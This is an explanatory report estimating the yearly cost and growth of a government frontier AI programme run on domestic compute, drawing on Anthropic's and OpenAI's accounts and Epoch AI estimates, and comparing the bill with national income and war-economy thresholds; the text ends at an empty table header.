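# Can a government sustain a frontier AI programme on domestic compute without a war economy?

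## What would a government programme involve, and what counts as a war economy?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Private companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, with Chinese developers some months behind. Many governments now regard AI as critical to their economies and security, and some would like frontier models to be developed within their borders and under their authority. Whether a government could sustain such a programme depends on how much of the country's income it would take, and on whether the state could buy what it needs at market prices or would have to commandeer it.

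A frontier programme is continuous research that keeps producing models at the frontier. Training one good model once is a much smaller undertaking.

### What the money buys

Most of the money goes on compute, meaning the processing power of AI chips and, by extension, the chips and the data centres that house them. Chips differ in processing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. They measure data centres by the electric power a site can draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Over the same two years its chips went from about 100,000 to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Computing power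 grew faster than power capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. On these figures, a gigawatt supported around half a million H100-equivalents in 2023 and nearly 900,000 in 2025.

The final training run, the long computation that turns data into a finished model, accounts for a minority of research costs, though public discussion tends to treat it as the whole cost of a model. Before a final run, researchers test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that final runs took about $500 million, or 10%, of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The shares were about 12% and 23% for Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that published accounts when they listed on the stock market. The sample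 is only three companies and the margins of error are wide, but a government that budgeted only for final runs would probably have to multiply its figure by four to ten to cover the research behind them.

Research compute covers experiments, training runs and the AI agents that now do part of the research. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Agents also run finished models, but that counts as research compute when they are testing ideas for the next model rather than answering customers. Agents may soon account for a large share of research compute. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

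Epoch AI has also split the total spending of three developers by purpose.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | (included above) | 27% | 15% |

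The Anthropic column is the least certain of the three because it relies on press reports of the company's projections. Later and better figures are consistent with it. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing's report on the company's IPO prospectus (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

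A government programme with no customers could avoid most of the cost of inference, but it would also forgo the income. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion in revenue (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

### Capital spending and yearly cost

Capital spending is money spent on chips, buildings and power plants that stay in use for several years. Running costs, such as electricity, repairs, salaries and rent, recur every year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending on AI in 2026 at nearly $700 billion, though some of that goes on leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

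Cost estimates can easily count the same chips twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A chip that Anthropic rents from Amazon appears in Amazon's accounts as capital spending and again in Anthropic's as a yearly cost. An estimate should include only one of the two.

Whether a government buys or rents chips mostly affects when it pays for them. If a set of chips costs $10 billion and lasts five years, a state that buys them pays the full amount at the start, while one that rents them pays somewhat more than $2 billion a year, since the owner will want interest and a profit. Anthropic has begun to use an arrangement between the two. Its partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute for five years. Forlini puts the total rent at $125.2 billion before interest, or about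 $25 billion a year.

### Why the spending does not stop

AI chips usually become outdated before they wear out, and they wear out much sooner than a dam, which a state can maintain for decades at modest cost. According to Epoch AI, the amount of compute a dollar buys has historically grown by about 30% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 2.2 times as much compute after three years and 3.7 times as much after five. A government that bought one large stock of chips and then stopped would still have working machines five years later, but a rival could then match them for about a quarter of the price. The old chips would also use more electricity for the same work, which matters where power is scarce.

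The scale of a frontier programme also keeps growing. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a yearly rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The company's prospectus gives investors a reason to expect further growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

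Flat budgets may be less damaging than AI companies imply, and a company that is raising money has an interest in presenting its spending as unavoidable. Epoch AI points out that constant capital spending can still increase the stock of compute for years, that chips would keep improving, and that developers can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. A government with a flat budget could therefore expect better models each year, but whether it stayed at the frontier would depend on what everyone else spent.

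A less ambitious government could run a trailing programme, which tries to stay a fixed time behind the frontier. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber skills in October 2026. A trailing programme must still advance as fast as the frontier, so it also needs money every year.

### Three senses of domestic compute

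Governments often describe their aim as "sovereign AI", a term that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls ill-defined because countries seek different degrees of control under the same name. Companies also use the term to sell products, and Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, describes Nvidia as a primary driver and beneficiary of it. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, more usefully divides the idea into three questions: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. With small changes, these questions give three senses of domestic compute.

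Compute is on home soil when the data centres stand on the state's territory, where its courts and police have authority over them. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), reports that the United States hosts around 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for everyone else. A country can build more if it has the money, the electricity and permission to import the chips.

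Compute is **under state control** when the government can decide in practice what the machines do and who may use them. State ownership or authority over a domestic company can provide that control, but having the machines in the country is not enough. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% of the value of projects with reported AI uses. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% of the total value. These estimates are rough because the paper uses investment as a stand-in for computing power and no operator could be identified for 36% of the value.

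Foreign operation of data centres matters because a state may claim authority over its companies wherever they work. The US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data they control regardless of where they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work abroad, as Tech Policy Press explains. Large cloud providers also normally operate the "control plane", the software that allocates computing resources and enforces rules on their use. S&P Global argues that whoever runs this software controls the infrastructure. A government could therefore host a very large data centre and still be unable to direct it without a foreign company's cooperation.

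**From home-made chips.** This is by far the most demanding sense, especially if "home-made" covers manufacturing as well as design. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but Song and colleagues note that Taiwan manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, so even the United States falls short of the stricter standard. *Sovereign AI* (2025) argues that a country without its own chip production stays exposed to disruptions in global supply, however many data centres it owns. China is trying to make its chips at home, at considerable expense and with a considerable loss of performance. Brookings (2026) also finds concentrated choke points beyond chips, from minerals and energy to models and talent.

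Whether a government could sustain a programme on domestic compute therefore depends on the sense of "domestic". The United States already has the compute on its soil and legal authority over the companies that run most of it, but it depends on factories in Taiwan to make the chips. A middle power, meaning a country other than the United States and China with substantial economic and technical capacity, could import chips and put a domestic operator in charge of them. Almost none of these countries can make the chips themselves for now.

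### Two tests of a war economy

In a war economy, the state takes a large part of national income for a single purpose and directs labour, materials and credit by order. An economy must meet both conditions to count as one, and each can be used as a test.

The share test measures the share of national income the programme takes each year. There is no agreed threshold, but the main belligerents of the Second World War spent a third or more of their national income on the war, so a programme that took one or two per cent would be far below that level.

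The compulsion test concerns how the state gets what it needs. In ordinary times a government that wants more steel offers a higher price, and other buyers make do with less. War makes this hard because demand jumps suddenly. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, by Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, describes the resulting dislocations and bottlenecks, which governments try to limit by intervening in the market. If the state outbids everyone, prices rise across the economy and its own bills rise with them. If it caps prices, people want to buy more than there is, so officials have to ration supplies. It may also order factories to fill government contracts first, or requisition goods and buildings. Japan's 1938 mobilisation law gave its government most of these powers, along with control over labour unions and the power to nationalise strategic industries.

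Governments can use compulsion to varying degrees. A single order that moves a data centre to the front of the queue for electrical transformers does not create a war economy, but orders that decide who gets chips, power, workers and loans across whole industries would come close. So far, prices have determined who gets these resources for AI. Epoch AI reports that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

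A programme can meet one of the two tests, compulsion and share of national income, and fail the other. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the US government seized that much compute by decree, it would be using compulsion but taking only about 0.15% of national income. The private build-out is closer to the opposite case. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3% of US national income, and the companies bought their chips, land and power through ordinary markets.

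### Three forms a programme can take

How much compulsion a programme involves depends heavily on who does the research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares giant projects run by technology companies, national projects, and a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies. A single government can build its own frontier programme, take over private laboratories, or pay a private laboratory to do the work.

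A state that builds its own programme hires the researchers, buys or rents the chips and runs the data centres. Epoch AI has estimated how large an American programme could become if it took the same share of resources as the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. This approach gives the government the most control, and an ordinary budget and ordinary contracts may be enough to run it. But the state pays the full cost and has to compete for staff with companies like Meta, which has offered leading researchers enormous pay packages.

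Taking over a private laboratory by forced purchase or requisition is compulsory, even if it affects only one or two firms. The government would gain trained models and whichever experienced staff chose to stay, but it might gain few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a government that seized either would inherit rental contracts and have to keep paying the cloud companies or extend the seizure to them. Google, by contrast, owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. However, about half of Google's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, so taking all of it would cut off many unrelated customers.

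A state can pay a private laboratory through research contracts, promises to buy its services, or public money for data centres. This needs no compulsion, and the laboratory's other customers carry part of the cost, but the government controls only what the contract covers. Anthropic has a similar problem with its suppliers. It warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, could put their own compute needs first. Any resulting shortage would also affect a government that relied on Anthropic, unless the government had secured a right to particular machines.

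## What does a year of frontier research cost?

Of the leading laboratories, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer enough financial detail to work out a yearly cost. Both rent most of their compute, so it appears in their accounts as a separate expense. Google and Meta own their chips and do not publish how much compute their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute. That would be nearly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to OpenAI's 1.7 million, but Google does not report what that compute costs.

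### Anthropic's accounts

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. The total follows from a December 2025 report by The Information, a technology news site, that the company expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion. The Information also reported a gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers took 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. The $4.1 billion is what Anthropic reportedly spent on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to mean all research compute.

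Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, now provides a check on these figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that sum for the first half of 2026, against $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025. Sacra, which researches private technology companies, gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's two compute figures imply that Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That falls between the $2.0 billion it spent in the quarter before and the just under $3.4 billion it spent in the quarter after, so the reconstruction looks sound, or perhaps slightly low.

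The accounts also give a rough split between research and serving. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion and research and development cost $9.7 billion. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs, but it cannot all be compute, because Anthropic's whole compute bill for the period was $8.945 billion. The research figure probably includes researchers' pay.

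Subtracting the compute used to serve customers from the total gives a better estimate of Anthropic's research compute. If serving customers took $2.4 billion, about $6.5 billion remained, or 73% of the total. Some of that may have gone to free users or the company's own office work, but most of it was probably research. At that pace, research compute would cost around $13 billion a year, three times the 2025 figure.

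The table sets Anthropic's compute bill beside its revenue.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | $2.01 | $0.55 | $0.58 |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |

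Customers now pay for nearly all of Anthropic's research. Serving costs of $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion leave a gross margin of 85%. Palazzolo uses the same figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. In the first half of 2025, serving costs took up nearly 90% of revenue, and investors had to fund almost everything else.

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, though far larger than any of these sums, is no guide to the cost of research. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, attributes about $72.4 billion of it to notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes rose in value with the company, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though the company pays out no cash. The operating loss in the table, which compares revenue with the cost of running the company, is more useful here.

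Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the previous two quarters combined. About half of that spending, $5.0 billion, was for compute under short-term commitments, which the company told investors costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The more expensive compute helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third.

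Long contracts are cheaper than short ones but commit the buyer to years of payments. Rijo puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Kahn notes that Anthropic must pay much of this even if its customers leave or cut their usage, which many can do at short notice. A government would have no customers to lose, but it would need to be able to commit money years ahead. If it could commit only a year at a time, it would probably pay closer to the short-term price.

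### OpenAI's compute bill

Figures for OpenAI are less detailed. According to Epoch AI, media reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute in 2025 at $16 billion, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. That implies a little over $6.4 billion, which is close to the $6.8 billion in Epoch AI's reconstruction and so supports the $16 billion figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the reports may share sources.

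Neither sum covers all the computing behind OpenAI's products, because Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models and runs them on its own machines. Epoch AI estimates that counting those machines would raise OpenAI's compute by around 25%, and by 50% at most. A government with no customers could ignore this extra compute.

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). These figures imply costs of about $21 billion, up from about $17 billion in the second quarter. The true total is probably higher, because adjusted figures usually exclude pay in shares. If OpenAI spread its $50 billion of compute spending evenly over the year, compute would make up about 60% of the quarter's costs. At Anthropic the share was 56%, based on the $17.5 billion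 of operating expenses in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

The reported figures do not divide OpenAI's $50 billion between research and serving. Anthropic's split may not hold for OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom pay nothing. A programme that matched OpenAI's research and did nothing else would cost less than $50 billion in compute, but it is hard to say how much less.

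### Why the price of a final training run misleads

News reports often give a cost for "training" a model, which may cover the final run alone or all of a company's research compute. The $4.1 billion reported for Anthropic's 2025 spending apparently covers all its research compute. If final runs took the same 10% to 23% of that compute as at the developers Epoch AI examined, they cost $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion, and other research cost more than $3 billion.

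Much of the rest goes on experiments. Full-size tests are too expensive for most ideas, so researchers train many small models that differ in one respect, such as the mix of data, and compare the results. They then repeat the promising tests at a larger scale, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. If a small test costs 1% as much as the final run and a larger one costs 10%, a hundred small tests and ten larger ones would together cost twice as much as the final run.

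Some runs also fail. Chips break, training becomes unstable, or the finished model turns out worse than its designers expected. Engineers can often restart from a saved copy, but sometimes they have to abandon the run. The usual way to price a final run is to multiply the chip-hours it used by an hourly rent, which leaves out failed attempts and the hours when a laboratory pays for chips that stand idle between jobs.

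After a long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Each attempt means running the model, sometimes for a long time, so this later training can need a great deal of compute, which an estimate covering only the first stage leaves out.

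AI research agents add a newer cost, because an agent that tests ideas needs compute both to run itself and to run its experiments. The number of human researchers a laboratory employs partly limits how many experiments it can run. Agents loosen that limit, so the compute budget becomes the main constraint. Anthropic expects agents to matter a great deal. In early November 2026, Rijo reports, it warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress attributable to AI. A few days later, the company said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

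A government could avoid many of these costs by only reproducing an existing model whose developers had published their methods, but it would then own a model that others already had. A frontier programme also has to pay for failed experiments, because it has to find out what works before anyone has published it.

### What a gigawatt costs to own

The companies' accounts show what it costs to rent compute. A government might prefer to own its machines, particularly if it wants them on its own soil and under its control. Estimates for a 1 GW data centre, including the chips, range from $32 billion to $40 billion. The yearly cost is the sum of each part's cost divided by the number of years it stays useful, plus the cost of electricity.

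At the higher price, chips and the equipment around them make up about 80% of the total, or $32 billion, and stay competitive for perhaps four or five years. The building, with its cooling and electrical equipment, accounts for the other $8 billion and lasts about 15 years. A site that draws a full gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $0.5 billion at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour.

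| Yearly cost of 1 GW | Chips last five years | Chips last four years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips ($32 billion) | $6.4 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Building ($8 billion over 15 years) | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Electricity | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Total, before rounding the parts | $7.5 billion | $9.1 billion |

Owning a gigawatt data centre therefore costs roughly $7.5 billion to $9 billion a year, or about $6 billion to $7.4 billion if it cost $32 billion to build.

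The yearly cost depends mostly on how long the chips are worth running. If that were only three years, the cost at the higher price would rise to nearly $12 billion. The price of electricity matters much less. Doubling it would add about half a billion dollars, or 6% to 7%, so a country with expensive power could still afford a gigawatt. Getting that much power to a single site is usually the harder problem.

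The table leaves out interest. With chips and buildings at various stages of their lives, a government would have on average about $20 billion tied up in each gigawatt. At 4% interest, that would cost another $0.8 billion a year. Repairs and technicians would also add to the bill, but they cost little compared with the chips.

### Why renting costs more

OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW during 2025, so it averaged about 1.25 GW if growth was steady. Its spending of $16 billion then comes to nearly $13 billion per gigawatt for the year, $4 billion to $5 billion more than the cost of ownership in the example. OpenAI paid about $15,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, or $1.74 an hour.

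Part of the gap may come from the averaging. OpenAI disclosed its capacity only at the end of each year. If most of the new machines arrived early in 2025, average capacity was higher and the price per gigawatt lower. In the extreme case, with all 1.9 GW running from January, OpenAI would have paid $8.4 billion per gigawatt and the gap would almost disappear. If capacity instead grew at a constant percentage rate, more of it arrived late in the year and the price was closer to $14 billion.

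The figures for 2026 suggest that most of the gap is real. Third-party forecasts collected by Epoch AI predict that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. With $50 billion of spending and steady growth in capacity, the price is again roughly $13 billion to $14.5 billion per gigawatt.

Besides interest and profit, the rent usually pays for storage, networks and support staff. It also has to cover the risk that new chips will make the old ones less valuable before the owner has recovered their cost, and the risk that the tenant will run out of money. The second risk is not negligible when the tenant loses more than $10 billion a quarter.

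Prices can also rise well above the average when a tenant is in a hurry. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up to $15 billion a year for one data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. At OpenAI's average price in 2025, $15 billion would have rented about a million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's share of the second site is unclear, so the premium can't be calculated, but Epoch AI thinks it may be large.

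A government that owned its machines might pay a quarter to a third less than it would to rent them, even after interest. Idle time could easily erase that saving, because a secret state facility probably could not rent out its idle chips as a cloud company can. If the machines did useful work only 70% of the time, each useful hour would cost over 40% more, and owning would cost about as much as renting at full use. The state would also need $40 billion per gigawatt before any research began.

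### What a government could leave out

The most obvious saving is not having to serve paying customers, but serving them took only about 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The programme would still need some inference to run research agents and test new models, and ministries would presumably want to use the results.

A government could save more by leaving out the commercial side of the business. Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026 were about $17 billion. Of that, $9.7 billion went to research and development, $2.4 billion to serving customers, and nearly $5 billion to sales, marketing, administration and other costs. A state programme would need administrators but no sales force. If it spent only what Anthropic spent on research and development, including staff, it would spend about $19 billion a year at the early 2026 rate.

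Removing the commercial business would cut Anthropic's costs by a little over 40%. But a government with no revenue would have had to fund the whole $9.7 billion for those six months, whereas Anthropic's operating loss was $0.7 billion.

### What a government would pay extra for

**Security.** Companies already protect their models from competitors and criminals. A state programme would also attract foreign intelligence services, and its sponsors would probably want guarded sites, vetted staff and computers with no internet connection. Some of that is ordinary construction spending, but delay may cost more. Vetting takes time and excludes some capable people, and researchers work more slowly when they cannot freely move code and data. Chips lose value in the meantime. In the example above, each month a finished gigawatt of chips stands unused wastes more than half a billion dollars of their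 value.

Inexperience would be expensive too, at least in the first years. Forlini reports that Anthropic divides its work among four families of chips with software that took "years of significant investment" to build. A new programme could buy only one kind of chip, but its engineers would still have to learn how to use hundreds of thousands of them efficiently. If they got 20% less useful work out of each machine than an established laboratory does, they would need 25% more machines to do the same research, which would add $12.5 billion to an annual bill of $50 billion.

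Staff costs are harder to estimate because private laboratories pay staff partly in shares, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. In the third quarter of 2026, its adjusted operating profit was about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, while its actual result was a loss of $0.6 billion. Nolan explains that the adjusted figure excludes share-based pay and the charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. The scheme accounted for $2.0 billion of the $3.1 billion difference, so share-based pay was probably around $1.1 billion for the quarter, or more than $4 billion a year.

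A government can't offer researchers shares as AI companies do. It could offer more cash instead, but this would probably meet some political opposition, since the salaries would be far above those of other public employees. Even then, the pay might not match what the companies offer, because early employees' shares have risen enormously in value and new recruits may hope for the same. Some researchers would accept less money to work for their country, but a government that relied on this would have to guess how many, and whether they were the ones it needed.

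### Three reference bills

The yearly cost of a frontier programme depends on how much research it does and what it owns at the start. Three figures cover most of the plausible range.

The lowest figure is about $4 billion, which is what Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025. It leaves out salaries, which could add half as much again or more. It is also out of date as the price of staying at the frontier, because Anthropic's research compute was already costing about three times as much in early 2026. It is still a useful minimum, since Anthropic produced some of the best models of the time with that much spending on research compute.

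The middle estimate is $50 billion, which is what OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026 and the largest such budget any laboratory has disclosed. It includes the cost of serving customers, most of which a government could avoid, but omits the staff a government would have to pay, so the two errors partly cancel out. The estimate is reasonable for a state that wants to match the biggest private laboratory and can rent compute from an existing industry.

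The highest figure is $125 billion, for a country that builds a programme from nothing. It has to pay for chips and data centres up front, as well as for the research, and cannot spread that cost by renting as OpenAI does. At $40 billion per gigawatt, $125 billion would buy about three gigawatts of new capacity, around 1.6 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

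## How fast does the bill grow?

The three reference bills each cover a single year, but staying at the frontier takes more compute every year. If a government's compute has to grow by a factor of g each year, and price-performance (the compute a dollar buys) improves by a factor of p, annual spending grows by a factor of g/p.

Suppose a laboratory needs four times as much compute next year as it rents now, so g is 4. If prices stayed the same, its bill would quadruple. If each dollar buys 30% more compute next year, p is 1.3 and the bill grows by a factor of 4/1.3, or about 3.1. At that rate, spending doubles in a little over seven months.

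Better chips slow the growth of the bill but don't stop it. After five years of 30% annual improvement, a dollar buys 3.7 times as much compute, but five years of fourfold annual growth multiply the amount required by about a thousand. The bill ends up around 275 times as large.

If growth is steady, the rule holds for a state that owns its chips as well as one that rents them, because a stock that quadruples every year needs purchases that quadruple too. A change of pace affects an owner more sharply. A state that expands its stock from 1 million chips to 4 million buys 3 million. Quadrupling the stock again takes another 12 million, but doubling it takes only 4 million, so halving the growth factor cuts that year's purchases by two thirds.

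### Measured growth

OpenAI's figures fit the rule well. Its power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 GW, and because its chips also became more efficient, its computing power grew about fourfold each year. The company spent $16 billion on compute in 2025. Multiplying that by 3.1 gives $49 billion for 2026, close to the $50 billion it expects to spend. Anthropic's compute bill has grown faster from a lower base, and in the first half of 2026 it was 3.8 times that of a year earlier.

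The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown by a factor of four to five a year, according to Epoch AI, although data on closed models are thin after early 2025. With p at 1.3, the cost of a run would grow by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8 a year. In 2024, Belfield assumed that a 2030 training run would use 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which implies slightly slower growth in compute, by a factor of about 3.7 a year. Even after seven years of cheaper chips, that run would cost about 1,600 times as much as GPT-4's. Belfield expected only the richest companies and states to be able to afford such runs.

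The industry as a whole grows more slowly than its leaders. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, which at p = 1.3 should buy 2.2 times as much new compute each year. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the total computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Either other buyers increased their spending faster than the large cloud companies did, or the compute a dollar buys rose by more than 30% a year. If p were 1.5, fourfold annual growth in compute would multiply the bill by 2.7 a year instead of 3.1.

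OpenAI's plans also point to slightly slower growth. It expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, and a gigawatt still costs $13 billion to $14.5 billion a year to rent, it would spend roughly $115 billion to $125 billion on compute in 2027, or 2.3 to 2.5 times its 2026 budget. Doubling and tripling each year are therefore reasonable low and high cases for the next few years.

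### Shares of national income

A $50 billion bill is about 0.16% of US GDP, which is about $32 trillion. The table starts from that bill in 2026 and holds GDP constant. The British columns assume a GDP of $4 trillion, an eighth of the American figure.

| | Bill doubles yearly | Share of US GDP | Share of British GDP | Bill triples yearly | Share of US GDP | Share of British GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
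| 2026 | $50 billion | 0.16% | 1.25% | $50 billion | 0.16% | 1.25% |
| 2027 | $100 billion | 0.3% | 2.5% | $150 billion | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| 2028 | $200 billion | 0.6% | 5% | $450 billion | 1.4% | 11% |
| 2029 | $400 billion | 1.3% | 10% | $1.35 trillion | 4.2% | 34% |
| 2030 | $800 billion | 2.5% | 20% | $4.05 trillion | 13% | 101% |

If the US bill doubles every year, it passes 1% of GDP in under three years and 10% in about six. If it triples every year, it passes 1% in under two years and 10% in under four. Ordinary economic growth barely changes this. With GDP rising by 5% a year in cash terms, a doubling bill would take six and a half years to reach 10% instead of six.

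Britain's bill starts above 1% of GDP. It passes 10% in three years if it doubles each year, and in under two if it triples. Tripling would bring it to about a third of national income by 2029, not far short of the share the United States spent on the Second World War at its height. If the bill doubles each year, an economy eight times larger would reach the same share only three years later, because three doublings make a factor of eight. The size of the opening bill matters little for the same reason. At that growth rate, a programme that began at $125 billion would reach any given share of GDP only 16 months before one that began at $50 billion.

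The bottom rows are an extrapolation of the trend, not a forecast. A laboratory could spend $4 trillion on compute in 2030 only if that much compute had been built, and the trend is most likely to break because the world cannot build data centres fast enough.

### Room to grow

The leading laboratories' use of compute has been growing faster than the total supply, so their share has risen. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served other developers, ordinary cloud customers, and uses such as social media recommendation systems.

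That leaves room for growth, but only for a few years. Suppose the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's stock triples. Their share would grow by a third annually, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. If the world's stock grew only as fast as recent chip sales, at 2.5 times a year, their share would go from 20% to 80% in about three years.

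After that, the laboratories can grow only as fast as the industry builds. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require worldwide capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even as chips improve. If spending is perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, doubling every year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Under the g/p rule, it would reach about $29 trillion, roughly a quarter of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically, in which case national income would also be much larger and the shares in the table smaller.

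Epoch AI's scenario is deliberately simple, and the laboratories might not win that much of the market, since long contracts tie up a lot of existing compute. But Dean (2025) had earlier reached a similar split in *Compute Forecast*, expecting the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year through 2027, with a factor of 2.25 from growth in world supply and a factor of 1.5 from the company's rising share.

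The supply of AI chips has grown partly because they have taken a larger share of existing production capacity. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2023, and might use 40% by 2027. As they fill the existing factories, output depends on how quickly TSMC can build new ones, and Dean expected growth in chip production to drop from 65% a year to around 25%. Money is also tightening. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. The companies can borrow the difference for a while, and Epoch AI's study of Anthropic found that finance was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the laboratories' growth.

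Most banks now expect a slowdown. JPMorgan forecasts that AI capital spending will nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off by early 2028, according to a 2026 China National Radio report on the banks' forecasts. Morgan Stanley expects the cloud companies' spending to grow by only 12% in 2028, and Capital Economics, a consultancy, expects AI investment to fall by about 10%. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* gives the consensus for the largest cloud companies as about $1 trillion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2030, or about 19% growth a year. The forecasters count different companies and kinds of spending, so their totals for 2026 differ by several hundred billion dollars, but none expects spending to double every year to the end of the decade.

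### The trillion-dollar cluster

In 2024, in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that training compute would keep growing about 3.2-fold a year to the end of the decade. On that path, the largest group of chips used to train one model would cost tens of billions of dollars in 2026, hundreds of billions in 2028 and more than $1 trillion in 2030, when it would draw 100 GW, over a fifth of American electricity production. He assumed that price-performance would improve by 35% a year and that total AI investment would double annually.

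| | Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI investment | Spending, or later forecasts |
|---|---|---|
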